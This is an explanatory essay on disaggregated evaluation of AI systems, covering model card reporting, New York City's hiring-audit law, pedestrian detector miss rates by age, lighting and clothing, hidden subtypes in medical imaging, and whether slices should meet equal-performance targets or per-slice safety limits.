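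### How often do published model cards include results by group?

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, displays each model's description file under the heading "Model card" without checking what the file contains. The number of files with that label is therefore a poor measure of how many developers follow the proposal.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a model card, and these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Only 15.4% of the cards had an evaluation section, while 74.3% had one on training. Only about a quarter of the evaluation sections discussed results, and these results tended to cover whole test sets. The researchers found sections by keyword and classified their sentences automatically, so they could have missed some results, but probably not enough to change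 the overall pattern.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports a similar pattern from July 2022. Of 55,280 models on the site, 21,902 had a non-empty card. In a random sample of 378 of these, the parts that developers seldom filled in included metrics and caveats.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read 132 documents by hand, including 50 from Hugging Face and 28 from companies. About 35% discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% supported the discussion with measurements. One company wrote that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but gave no test results to show whether this worked. Another 45 documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its key information.

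The best example they found, Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, was close to a safety document. PeopleNet detects people, bags and faces, and the card warns that it may perform poorly on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in dark conditions. An engineer could turn each warning directly into a slice but would still need a miss rate for it.

More recent evidence is thinner. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 Hugging Face cards, of which over 90% included evaluation metrics, about 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially. These percentages are far higher than the earlier ones, but the samples and methods differ too much to show that practice has improved. The study also didn't count how many cards gave results by group. A card can mention bias by saying only that a model "may be biased", which is much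 easier than reporting a table of error rates.

Leaderboards, which people often use to compare large language models, have the same problem. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI development, and the models' ranking varied with the type of prompt. A lawyer who picked the top model overall would be relying heavily on votes on software and AI prompts.

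Public documents for AI medical devices often omit the demographics of study participants, despite the FDA's long history with trial results by group. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the documents for 692 devices that the agency authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported participants' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not report their age. Manufacturers may have given the agency more information than it published, but a doctor who reads only the public documents usually can't tell whether anyone tested the device on patients like theirs.

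### What happened when New York made reporting compulsory

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires, about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices to job seekers from 13.

This doesn't mean 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software and reasonably decide that the law applies to only one of them. An employer with no published audit might also have no such tool, or might be withholding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

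Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and the reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios were in results by race or by race and sex combined. An auditor who reported results only by sex would have found none of them, which is good evidence for the city's decision to require combined categories.

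The audits had serious defects, however. In 83%, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and several audits had more applicants with unknown details than with known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. For a category with *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants of unknown category, the selection rate must lie between

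s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Both figures assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the category. The lower one assumes the tool rejected them all, and the higher one that it selected them all. For example, if the tool selected 50 of 100 known applicants and there were another 100 unknown applicants, the true selection rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. On this basis, 70% of the published impact ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across categories in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

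Some audits provided almost no evidence of whether a hiring tool was biased. The rule allows auditors to use test data if an employer has too few real applicants, and in at least one case an auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which could only test the auditor's arithmetic. More than half the audits contained impact ratios above 1. This is impossible under the rule, which compares each category with the most selected one, but the auditors had used a different category as the baseline.

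### Why do some organisations report and others don't?

A detailed template helps, but people tend to report only what it requires. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the categories the city required, with nothing on age or disability. A regulator that prescribes a list of safety slices should expect similar results, and would need another way to make manufacturers look for dangerous conditions not on the list.

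Voluntary reporting seems to depend on who is publishing and why. Bhat and colleagues found fuller documentation from companies, and from developers on the code-sharing site GitHub who had chosen to adopt model cards, than on Hugging Face, where the "model card" label is automatic. Liang and colleagues found that 47% of the 100 most downloaded models had an evaluation section, about three times the overall share. Developers with many users, or with a reputation to protect, probably have more to gain from good documentation. Collecting and labelling enough test data for every slice is a bigger obstacle than writing the card. A Hugging Face employee took about 40 minutes to write each of 42 detailed cards for the study, and the data work takes far longer.

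Employers in New York had reasons not to publish. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Safety engineers face a similar problem, because a published table showing a high miss rate at night could appear in court after a nighttime crash.

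The city also did little to find employers who should have reported. The New York State Comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right department.

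The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Job applicants rarely know that a tool has screened them, so a system that relies on their complaints will miss most violations. The City of New York has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

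Regulators who approve products before sale have more power to obtain per-group results, because they can refuse an application that lacks them. The medical device figures suggest that these regulators must also require publication for anyone else to benefit from the results.

The available software also affects what developers report. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 software packages that developers use to test models. Only 22.8% calculate the uncertainty of a score, although the model card proposal asked for confidence intervals wherever possible. Developers can calculate the intervals themselves, but many will publish whatever their software produces.

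Missing labels may be the hardest obstacle for fairness auditors, because applicants can decline to state their race and an employer can't reliably work it out afterwards. Safety engineers have an advantage because, if nobody recorded whether it was dark or raining during a test drive, they can usually check the video.

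## Should slices be defined by who is affected or by what can go wrong?

Fairness researchers usually define slices as groups of people. They take these groups from discrimination law, which protects attributes such as race, sex, age and disability, and from the history and social theory that explain why those attributes matter. Safety engineers usually start with an accident, ask what could cause it, and turn the answers into slices, such as pedestrians half hidden by a parked car.

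A safety evaluation needs slices defined by who is affected and slices defined by what can go wrong, because each kind catches failures that the other misses. Some automatic brakes don't respond to people in reflective clothing, a group that an evaluation based only on legally protected groups would not test separately. Several detectors missed women more often than men in the dark, but an engineer who works only from known causes of failure would have little reason to make that comparison.

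### From a hazard to a tagging rule

Suppose the hazard is a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian. An engineer can get from there to a slice in four steps:

1. Describe the harmful event. A car hits someone crossing the road because its detector didn't find them in time.
2. List what could make the detector fail. The person may cover too few pixels, an object may hide part of their body, or bright light may wash out the image.
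3. Name the conditions on the road that lead to each failure, such as distance, occlusion (something blocking the view) and glare.
4. Write a rule for each condition, precise enough that two people would tag the same images.

| Condition | Why the detector might fail | Example of a tagging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The person covers few pixels | The person is more than 40 metres from the camera |
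| Occlusion | An object hides part of the body | An object hides both knees and both ankles |
| Headlamp glare | Another car's lights wash out the person's outline | A car with its headlamps on faces the camera from the next lane, within 2.5 metres of the person's path |

The glare rule is adapted from Euro NCAP, which awards safety stars to new cars in Europe. Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies a night test in which a stationary car faces the test car from the middle of the next lane, with its low beams and the streetlights on. The front of the stationary car must be between 1.5 and 2.5 metres from the line a dummy walks along. Without such detail, one laboratory might test with a car 50 metres away and another with a car right beside the dummy, and both would report results for "glare".

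A vague rule can also hide the most dangerous cases. Many datasets record only whether a pedestrian is partly hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) looked at which body part was hidden, using eight detectors and 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. On average, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12.2 points higher for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 points higher for an eye, ear or the nose. Someone stepping out from behind a parked car usually has hidden legs, so a slice for hidden legs matches that hazard more closely than a slice for any occlusion.

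The same detectors missed people seen from the side more often than people facing towards or away from the camera. This is a concern because people seen from the side are often crossing the road. Khoshkdahan and colleagues describe their work as a fairness evaluation and use a standard fairness measure, the difference between two groups' miss rates, although leg visibility is not a protected attribute. The calculations used in a fairness audit evidently work just as well on slices defined by hazards.

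Engineers still need a way to decide which conditions to include. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, explains how Euro NCAP chose the variations it added to its tests in 2026. Its working group found candidates in crash records, laboratory tests and published research, then favoured those that mattered in real crashes, challenged current systems and were repeatable. The list includes darkness, low sun, headlamp glare, rain, fog, dirt, roadside clutter, obstructions and unusual clothing. In early trials, some cars braked much less effectively after a change as small as adding traffic cones beside the road.

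Repeatability is a sensible requirement for an organisation that has to compare cars fairly, but a manufacturer shouldn't drop a slice because it is hard to stage. For example, Euro NCAP doesn't test for low sun on the track and relies on manufacturers' own road data.

Some evaluators use the hazard as the slice. Safety benchmarks for language models commonly sort their prompts by kind of harm, such as self-harm or weapons, and give a score for each. *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (2026) does something similar for a model that answers questions about street images. The model found only 17% of construction zones and 24% of surface hazards. It was right about stairs 95% of the time, but mostly because it answered that there were none, which is usually true. These categories show which harms a model handles badly, but not what makes it fail.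 A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request in English and comply in another language, and a single score for "weapons" would hide the difference. Evaluators therefore need to divide each hazard category further by conditions such as language.

### Is the slice "child" or "small in the image"?

The best-known test of pedestrian detectors by group shows why the choice of slice is difficult. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Four of the detectors were general-purpose and four were specifically for pedestrians. Two annotators labelled gender and age, and one dataset already had labels for skin tone. These are the miss rates, averaged over the eight detectors:

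| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults. Miss rates for children ranged from 26% with Faster RCNN, a general-purpose detector, to 61% with PRNet, a pedestrian detector. The night figure for children is less certain because it comes from only about 70 children.

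Skin tone made little difference on average, but three of the general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, cite the same study as evidence that detectors miss darker-skinned people more often, which doesn't match these figures.

Darkness was associated with a much larger increase in misses than gender or skin tone was. The day and night images show different people and often different cities, so darkness may not account for the whole increase. The detectors were public research models, some several years old at the time. Their miss rates are evidence of a pattern in detectors of that period, but they can't be used as estimates for cars on sale now.

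Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children look smaller. They found that the boxes annotators had drawn around children tended to be small, and so did the boxes around pedestrians the detectors missed. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't compare children with adults of the same size in the image.

An invented example shows that size could account for the whole gap:

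| | Share who look small | Miss rate if small | Miss rate if large | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 30% | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| Children | 70% | 60% | 10% | 45% |

This detector performs identically on a child and an adult of the same pixel height, yet its overall rates are close to the published ones. A different detector could produce the same overall rates by missing children more often at every size, perhaps because its training data contained few of them. Fixing that detector would require more training images of children, whereas a higher-resolution camera might be enough for the one in the table. To tell the two detectors apart, the engineer needs both the age and the pixel height of each pedestrian.

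Earlier evidence doesn't settle why detectors miss children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 older detection methods on 589 pedestrians who were close to the camera and mostly unobstructed. Of these methods, 27 missed children more often, including all of the 24 best. Testing only on close pedestrians reduces the effect of size but doesn't remove it, since a nearby child still covers fewer pixels than a nearby adult. Brandão suggests that children may also be missed because they are scarce in the data, making up 7% of the pedestrians in this test, and because they move in more varied ways, such as running or bending down.

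More recent work counts slightly against the idea about movement. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors were better at finding people with bent knees or legs apart than people standing with their legs together, so a running child should be easier to detect than one waiting at the kerb. The result held when they left out everyone under 110 pixels tall, so it wasn't a side effect of size. However, they didn't label age, so their study doesn't test the finding about children.

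A simulator could help settle the matter. Pathiraja and colleagues used the Carla simulator to vary the weather and the pedestrians' body size and skin tone under controlled conditions. An engineer could use the same approach to place a child and a more distant adult on the same street so that both have the same height in pixels. This comparison is nearly impossible to arrange with ordinary photographs, though its value would depend on how realistic the simulated child is.

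### Why keep both slices?

Even if size turned out to explain everything, a slice for small figures couldn't replace one for children. A person's height in the image depends on their real height and their distance from the camera:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height / distance

Suppose the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels. An adult 1.75 metres tall appears 60 pixels tall at 58 metres, and a child 1.15 metres tall appears 60 pixels tall at 38 metres. The two might be equally hard to detect, but a car travelling at 50 km/h would reach the adult in 4.2 seconds and the child in 2.8, so it has a third less time to correct a miss if the small figure is a child. An engineer who saw only the combined result for small figures would not know how many of the misses were this urgent.

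A slice for children isn't enough either, because it groups a child ten metres away with one at the limit of the camera's range. It also leaves out other people who look small. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of research on protecting pedestrians and cyclists, notes that wheelchair users' low profile can lead to missed detections. Disability is a protected attribute, but Li and colleagues left it out because annotators can't identify it consistently from a car's camera. A slice for low or small figures would include many wheelchair users without requiring annotators to label disability.

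The study included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, partly so that the annotators could judge age and gender confidently. With the camera in the example, this rule would exclude adults more than 70 metres away and children more than 46 metres away. The 43.9% miss rate for children therefore comes from relatively easy images and doesn't cover cases such as a child stepping out from behind a van.

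This problem will affect most evaluations by group. Annotators need a good view of someone to judge which group they belong to, and many of the most dangerous situations are dangerous because the view is bad. Hazard slices can include those situations because a rule about distance or occlusion doesn't depend on knowing the person's group.

Group slices can also reveal failures that nobody predicted. By day, the detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate. At night, all eight missed women more often, six by a statistically significant margin. An engineer who tested only distance, occlusion and glare would probably never have compared men with women, since those conditions give no obvious reason to expect a difference. With this result, they could start investigating clothing, posture or where people were standing.

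### Reflective clothing

Reflective clothing is a slice that matters for safety but would not appear on a list of demographic groups. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, tested the automatic brakes of three 2023 cars at night. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes 167 runs in which a car approached a crossing dummy at 40 km/h. The testers varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints.

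This table shows how much each car slowed, on average, with its low beams on and the crossing lit at the level that US authorities recommend:

| Car | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda didn't slow for the dummy with reflective strips, under any lighting. The strips are meant to help human drivers, who can recognise a person from the way the joints move. Kidd and Spivey don't know the cause, but suggest that the braking systems may have detected disconnected pieces instead of a human form. The Subaru hit the dummy in only one of its 53 runs, so the problem was avoidable.

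The test was small, with at most three runs for each combination of clothing, lighting and walking direction, but zero braking under all three lighting levels is unlikely to be chance. A bigger concern is that the result may not apply to real workwear, which puts reflective strips on fluorescent fabric rather than on black. *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), from the American motoring organisation AAA, partly addresses this by testing four newer cars with a dummy in the kind of high-visibility outfit that road workers and emergency crews wear. By day, the cars avoided 95% of collisions with the dummy. At night, the effect of the outfit ranged from better avoidance to a complete failure to detect the dummy.

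Better average performance doesn't guarantee that such a failure will disappear. The cars in AAA's new test avoided 60% of collisions at night, compared with none in its 2019 test, yet one of them could still fail to detect a road worker.

Standard test dummies help explain how manufacturers could overlook the problem. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the dummies in its usual tests wear black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's night test with those dummies. A manufacturer that tunes its brakes to one outfit can do well in the rating without learning how the brakes respond to other outfits.

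An engineer could have found this slice by asking who stands on a road at night and what they wear. The SMIRK developers' filter failed on a construction worker for much the same reason. In both cases, the people at risk could be grouped by occupation, but their occupation mattered only because it determined their clothes. A slice defined by clothing also covers runners and cyclists who wear similar strips.

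### Subtypes hidden inside a diagnosis

In medical data, a correct label can hide dangerous cases. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one.

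The researchers measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without. It seems to have learned partly to detect the treatment. It therefore performed worse on untreated patients, who could die if a doctor relied on it.

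A hazard analysis might have found this failure before anyone ran the model. The harm occurs when a doctor leaves a collapsed lung untreated because the model missed it. That can't happen to a patient whose lung already has a drain, so the obvious slice to test is patients without drains. Splitting the results by age, sex or race wouldn't have isolated the failure, and neither would splitting them by diagnosis, because every patient in that slice had the same diagnosis.

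Hip fracture detection shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. A model missed 1.9% of fractures overall but 10% of the subtle ones, where a doctor is most likely to want help. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they had little effect on the overall rate.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find hidden subtypes:

- **List them in advance.** Experts write down the subtypes that matter and label the test data accordingly. This works for the subtypes they think of, and it takes a lot of time.
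- **Study the errors.** An expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist found the problem with chest drains this way, but reviewers can easily overlook a rare subtype.
- **Let a program group the images.** The program sorts images by how the model represents them internally, and a person then examines the groups with many errors.

The automatic method worked well for the collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 84% of the images in the group with few errors and 17% of those in the group with many. It barely worked on a set of bone and joint X-rays, where metal implants appeared in 26% and 29% of the two groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a general reason such methods can fail. Developers train models to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners. If that variation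 causes errors, a program that uses only the model's internal representation may not find it.

These methods would suit road safety too. An engineer who looked through a detector's misses might notice a cluster of people carrying umbrellas and add a slice for them. The engineer should then test the new slice on fresh images, because anyone who searches through enough errors will find some coincidental patterns.

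### What if the labels are wrong?

Every slice depends on labels, and fairness auditors have long had to deal with unreliable ones. Race or gender labels based on a photograph record how someone looks to an annotator, which may differ from how they identify. *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (Hall, Chern and colleagues, 2023) describes further problems with inferring groups from existing captions. Annotators may write "female doctor" for a woman but just "doctor" for a man, so a search for gendered words would find the women more reliably. Some captions in one popular dataset used "mother" and "child" for pairs of animals.

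Agreement between annotators is a useful check, but simple percentages can be misleading. About 97% of the pedestrians with age labels in *Bias Behind the Wheel* were adults. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in that proportion, without looking at the images, would agree 94% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

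A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Their annotators scored between 0.83 and 0.93 for age, which is very good. But two people can agree and both be wrong. If both mistake a short adult for a child, the slice for children will include short adults, which makes it even harder to tell whether the detector struggles with children or with small people.

Missing labels can also make a detector look better than it is. The study has about 16,000 gender labels and 20,000 age labels, and the average miss rate was roughly 21% for people with a gender label and 24% for people with an age label. This is probably because people whose gender is hard to judge are also hard to detect. An auditor who drops everyone without a label would then exclude some of the people who are hardest to detect.

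Conditions can also be hard to label, even though annotators don't have to judge anyone's identity. The annotators and an arbitrator couldn't tell whether it was raining in 1,856 of 5,933 images (31%). A record of whether the wipers were on would have helped. Glare and occlusion are even harder to label because they come in degrees, so reasonable people could disagree about where to draw the line.

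A poor tag usually makes a dangerous slice look safer. Suppose a detector misses 40% of pedestrians in glare and 5% of the others, and only 60% of the images tagged "glare" really contain it. If the tagging mistakes are unrelated to the detector's mistakes, the measured rate is

(0.6 × 40%) + (0.4 × 5%) = 26%

The engineer would see a much smaller problem than the real one, and more test images wouldn't correct it. Fairness auditors have the same difficulty, since assigning people to the wrong group tends to make two groups' results look more alike. To estimate the tagging error, the engineer can have people check a random sample of the tagged images, along with some untagged ones to see what the rule missed.

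Software can tag far more images than people can, and it can give each tag a probability. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for medical images that lack records of the patient's age or the image quality. The program estimates the probabilities of the missing details from each image, then adjusts them using a small set of images with real records. An image that is 70% likely to be out of focus could then count as 0.7 of an image in the out-of-focus slice.

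Producing tags from the image is risky in safety testing because a program that tags partly hidden people can't tag anyone it fails to find, and the car's detector may miss the same people. Where possible, engineers should get the tag from a different source. For example, they can calculate whether the sun was low and straight ahead from the time and the car's position and heading, even if glare washed out the image. This calculation will wrongly include cloudy days and streets where a building blocked the sun, but those errors don't depend on whether the detector could see the pedestrian.

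## Should slices perform equally, or should each one meet a limit?

Once engineers have defined and labelled their slices, they have to decide which results are good enough. Fairness researchers have mostly asked for equal performance across groups. A safety assessor needs a limit for each slice, because a system can be equally dangerous in every slice. Comparing slices can still expose a fault or show who bears the risk, but a system shouldn't pass or fail on those comparisons alone.

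### The competing targets

The most common fairness target is to make some error rate equal across groups. Under "equal opportunity", a system must find the same share of real cases in every group, so the miss rates are equal. "Equalised odds" requires equal false positive rates as well. Under a worst-group target, also called minimax fairness, the best model is the one whose highest group error rate is lowest.

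The safety target has two parts. The risk in each slice must stay below a limit, and the total risk must stay below another. If miss rates *m* stand in for risk, the targets are:

| Target | Condition |
|---|---|
| Parity | m₁ = m₂ = … |
| Worst group | The largest *m* is as low as any available model can make it |
| Safety | m₁ ≤ L₁, m₂ ≤ L₂, …, and the overall rate ≤ T |

The limits L₁ and L₂ can differ, since a miss at high speed does more harm than one at walking pace.

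Here are four invented detectors. In each case 80% of the pedestrians appear by day and 20% at night, the limit for each slice is 5%, and the limit for the total is 3%.

| Detector | Day | Night | Total | Equal? | Both slices within 5%? | Total within 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 12% | 12% | Yes | No | No |
| B | 1% | 4% | 1.6% | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 1% | 9% | 2.6% | No | No | Yes |
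| D | 4% | 4% | 4% | Yes | Yes | No |

Detector A achieves parity but is the most dangerous of the four. Detector B's miss rate is four times as high at night, so it would score badly on a ratio like NIST's, but it is the only one that meets every limit. An assessor who checked only the total would pass C, and one who checked only the slices would pass D.

Existing vehicle standards tend to focus on either individual hazards or total risk. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that carmakers who follow ISO 26262 usually work through the hazards one at a time until none carries an unreasonable risk. The standard doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, addresses the vehicle's overall risk and strongly recommends summing the risks.

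Hazardous industries have used both kinds of limit for decades. Burnup and Smith, who are risk consultants, say that 2001 guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive set clear boundaries for the risk to an individual and gave separate advice on risk to groups. Risktec, another consultancy, puts the usual maximum at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and companies must make any risk between that level and the maximum as low as is reasonably practicable.

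These limits are openly unequal, allowing workers ten times as much risk as the public. They also depend on judgement. The regulator chose 1 in 1,000 because miners, quarry workers, demolition crews and deep-sea fishers already faced about that much risk, and Risktec considers the figure lenient for oil and gas sites. Anyone who sets a limit for a slice will have to defend the level they chose, which someone who asks for equal performance doesn't have to do.

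### Why the best possible model performs unequally

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, by Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, describes a further problem with parity. Even with unlimited and representative data, a model that makes the best possible use of its information usually wouldn't perform equally well for every group.

In the paper's simplest case, the same evidence implies the same risk for everybody, but the groups have different mixes of cases. Suppose a clinic predicts a disease from a blood measurement. A patient with a reading of 0 has a 50% chance of having the disease, and one with a reading of −2 has a 27% chance, whatever their group. Readings average −2 in group 1 and 0 in group 2. The ideal model gives each patient their true risk, and the clinic flags everyone at 50% or above. The blood test is invented, but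 the results below follow from the settings of one of the paper's simulations.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 28% | 50% |
| Flagged | 2% | 50% |
| Share of sick patients missed | 96% | 40% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 72% | 60% |

The gap in miss rates is very large, even though the model has no correctable mistake. Most of the sick patients in group 1 have readings at which illness is less likely than not. Adding group membership as an input wouldn't help, because the reading already contains all the relevant information. An auditor who compared accuracy instead of miss rates would conclude that the model served group 2 badly, not group 1.

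The clinic might still be wrong to use a 50% threshold if missing the disease is dangerous. To choose a threshold, it has to decide how much harm to tolerate, and it can't decide that from the gap between the groups.

Pfohl and colleagues also consider cases where the same evidence means different things in different groups, or where the disease is more common in one group. Even ideal prediction doesn't guarantee equal performance in any of these cases, so a performance gap alone doesn't prove that a model is defective.

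Equal performance across slices doesn't prove that a model is sound, either. Suppose a detector misses 20% of men and 20% of women, but the women in the test images mostly stood closer to the camera. They should have been easier to find, so the detector is probably worse at finding a woman than a man at the same distance.

### Comparing like with like

The remedy that Pfohl and colleagues propose is to adjust for the mix of cases before comparing:

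1. Choose a characteristic that might explain the gap, such as pedestrians' height in pixels.
2. Reweight the comparison cases so that they have the same mix of that characteristic as the slice.
3. Subtract the reweighted error rate from the slice's actual rate. If the result is close to zero, the characteristic accounts for the gap.

This would separate the two explanations for why detectors miss children more often. In the invented example from the discussion of children and size, the detector missed 60% of small figures and 10% of large ones, whatever their age. Its miss rate was 25% for adults, 30% of whom looked small, and 45% for children, 70% of whom did. Giving the adults the children's mix of sizes changes their rate to

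(0.7 × 60%) + (0.3 × 10%) = 45%

The gap disappears, so size explains all of it. If another detector missed 25% of adults and 45% of children at every size, reweighting would leave the adults' miss rate at 25% and the gap at 20 points.

Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with the whole population instead of with one other group. They weight each person by the probability that someone with those characteristics belongs to the group. Comparing two groups directly can require extreme weights when very few members of one resemble members of the other, and a few unusual cases then dominate the result.

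One test of the method used California census data and models that predicted whether people earned over $50,000 or had public health insurance. Adjusting for the models' inputs, such as age and education, explained more of the gaps between racial groups for income than for insurance. Adding race as an input improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other inputs were related to insurance coverage differently in different groups.

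The method has a serious weakness for safety because a badly trained model can pass it. Suppose a detector misses small figures only because its developers trained it on few of them. It will miss small adults and small children alike, so adjusting for size will remove the gap between adults and children, even though more training images would help the detector find both. Adjusting for size doesn't separate images that are hard for any detector from images that are hard only for this one.

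### Does difficulty excuse a high miss rate?

The eight pedestrian detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel* missed 19% of adults by day and 38% at night. Dark images contain less information, so even an ideal detector might do worse on them. A fairness auditor who learned that one group was missed more often only because it appeared in more night images might reasonably stop calling the detectors biased.

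A safety assessor has to use the actual miss rate rather than the adjusted one, because the actual rate is what someone crossing a dark road faces. If the limit is 5% and the slice's miss rate is 38%, the slice fails, even if there is a good explanation for the rate.

The explanation does help the engineer choose a remedy. If the developers had too few night images, they can collect more. If the images don't contain enough information, more training won't help much, and the developers need a better camera or another kind of sensor. Otherwise the car has to drive more slowly in the dark or not at all. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless car must enforce such a restriction itself and respond safely if conditions change during a journey.

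### Making the better-served group worse off

Developers can also achieve parity without helping anyone, by making results worse for the group that was better served. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this "levelling down" and illustrates it with a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than white patients.

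The developers can first flag more of the Black patients with uncertain results. This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms, until there are too many to justify going further. If a gap remains, the developers can close it only by flagging fewer white patients, which leaves more white patients with undiagnosed cancer and helps no Black patients.

This can happen without developers intending it. They typically choose the most accurate model that satisfies the parity condition, and the way to satisfy it with the least loss of accuracy is to change the least certain decisions in both groups, from negative to positive in one and from positive to negative in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both the better-served group ended up worse off. They also cite a computer vision analysis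 by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods reduced the number of true cases detected in every group. Developers often report only the size of the gap between groups, so readers wouldn't notice the loss.

Levelling down is sometimes defensible. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of college sports, where some men's teams have long received much more money than women's and most colleges couldn't afford to fund everyone at that level. They also describe an Oregon county that suspended all marriage licences until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. But scarcity doesn't justify levelling down a pedestrian detector, because detecting pedestrians by day doesn't use up anything needed to detect them at night. Nor is levelling down needed to put pressure on a manufacturer, since a regulator can withhold approval without making any car less safe.

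Worst-group targets avoid this problem, as Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) explain in *Minimax Group Fairness*. If a model has the same error rate *g* for every group, then the model with the lowest worst-group error rate has a rate of at most *g* for every group, so no group does worse under it. If some group does better, returning to equal rates would require adding errors on purpose.

To find such a model, Diana and colleagues train repeatedly. After each round they give more weight to the groups with high error rates, so that the next model concentrates on them. The final system picks at random among the models from all the rounds. This works mathematically but is awkward for a brake, which engineers want to behave the same way every time.

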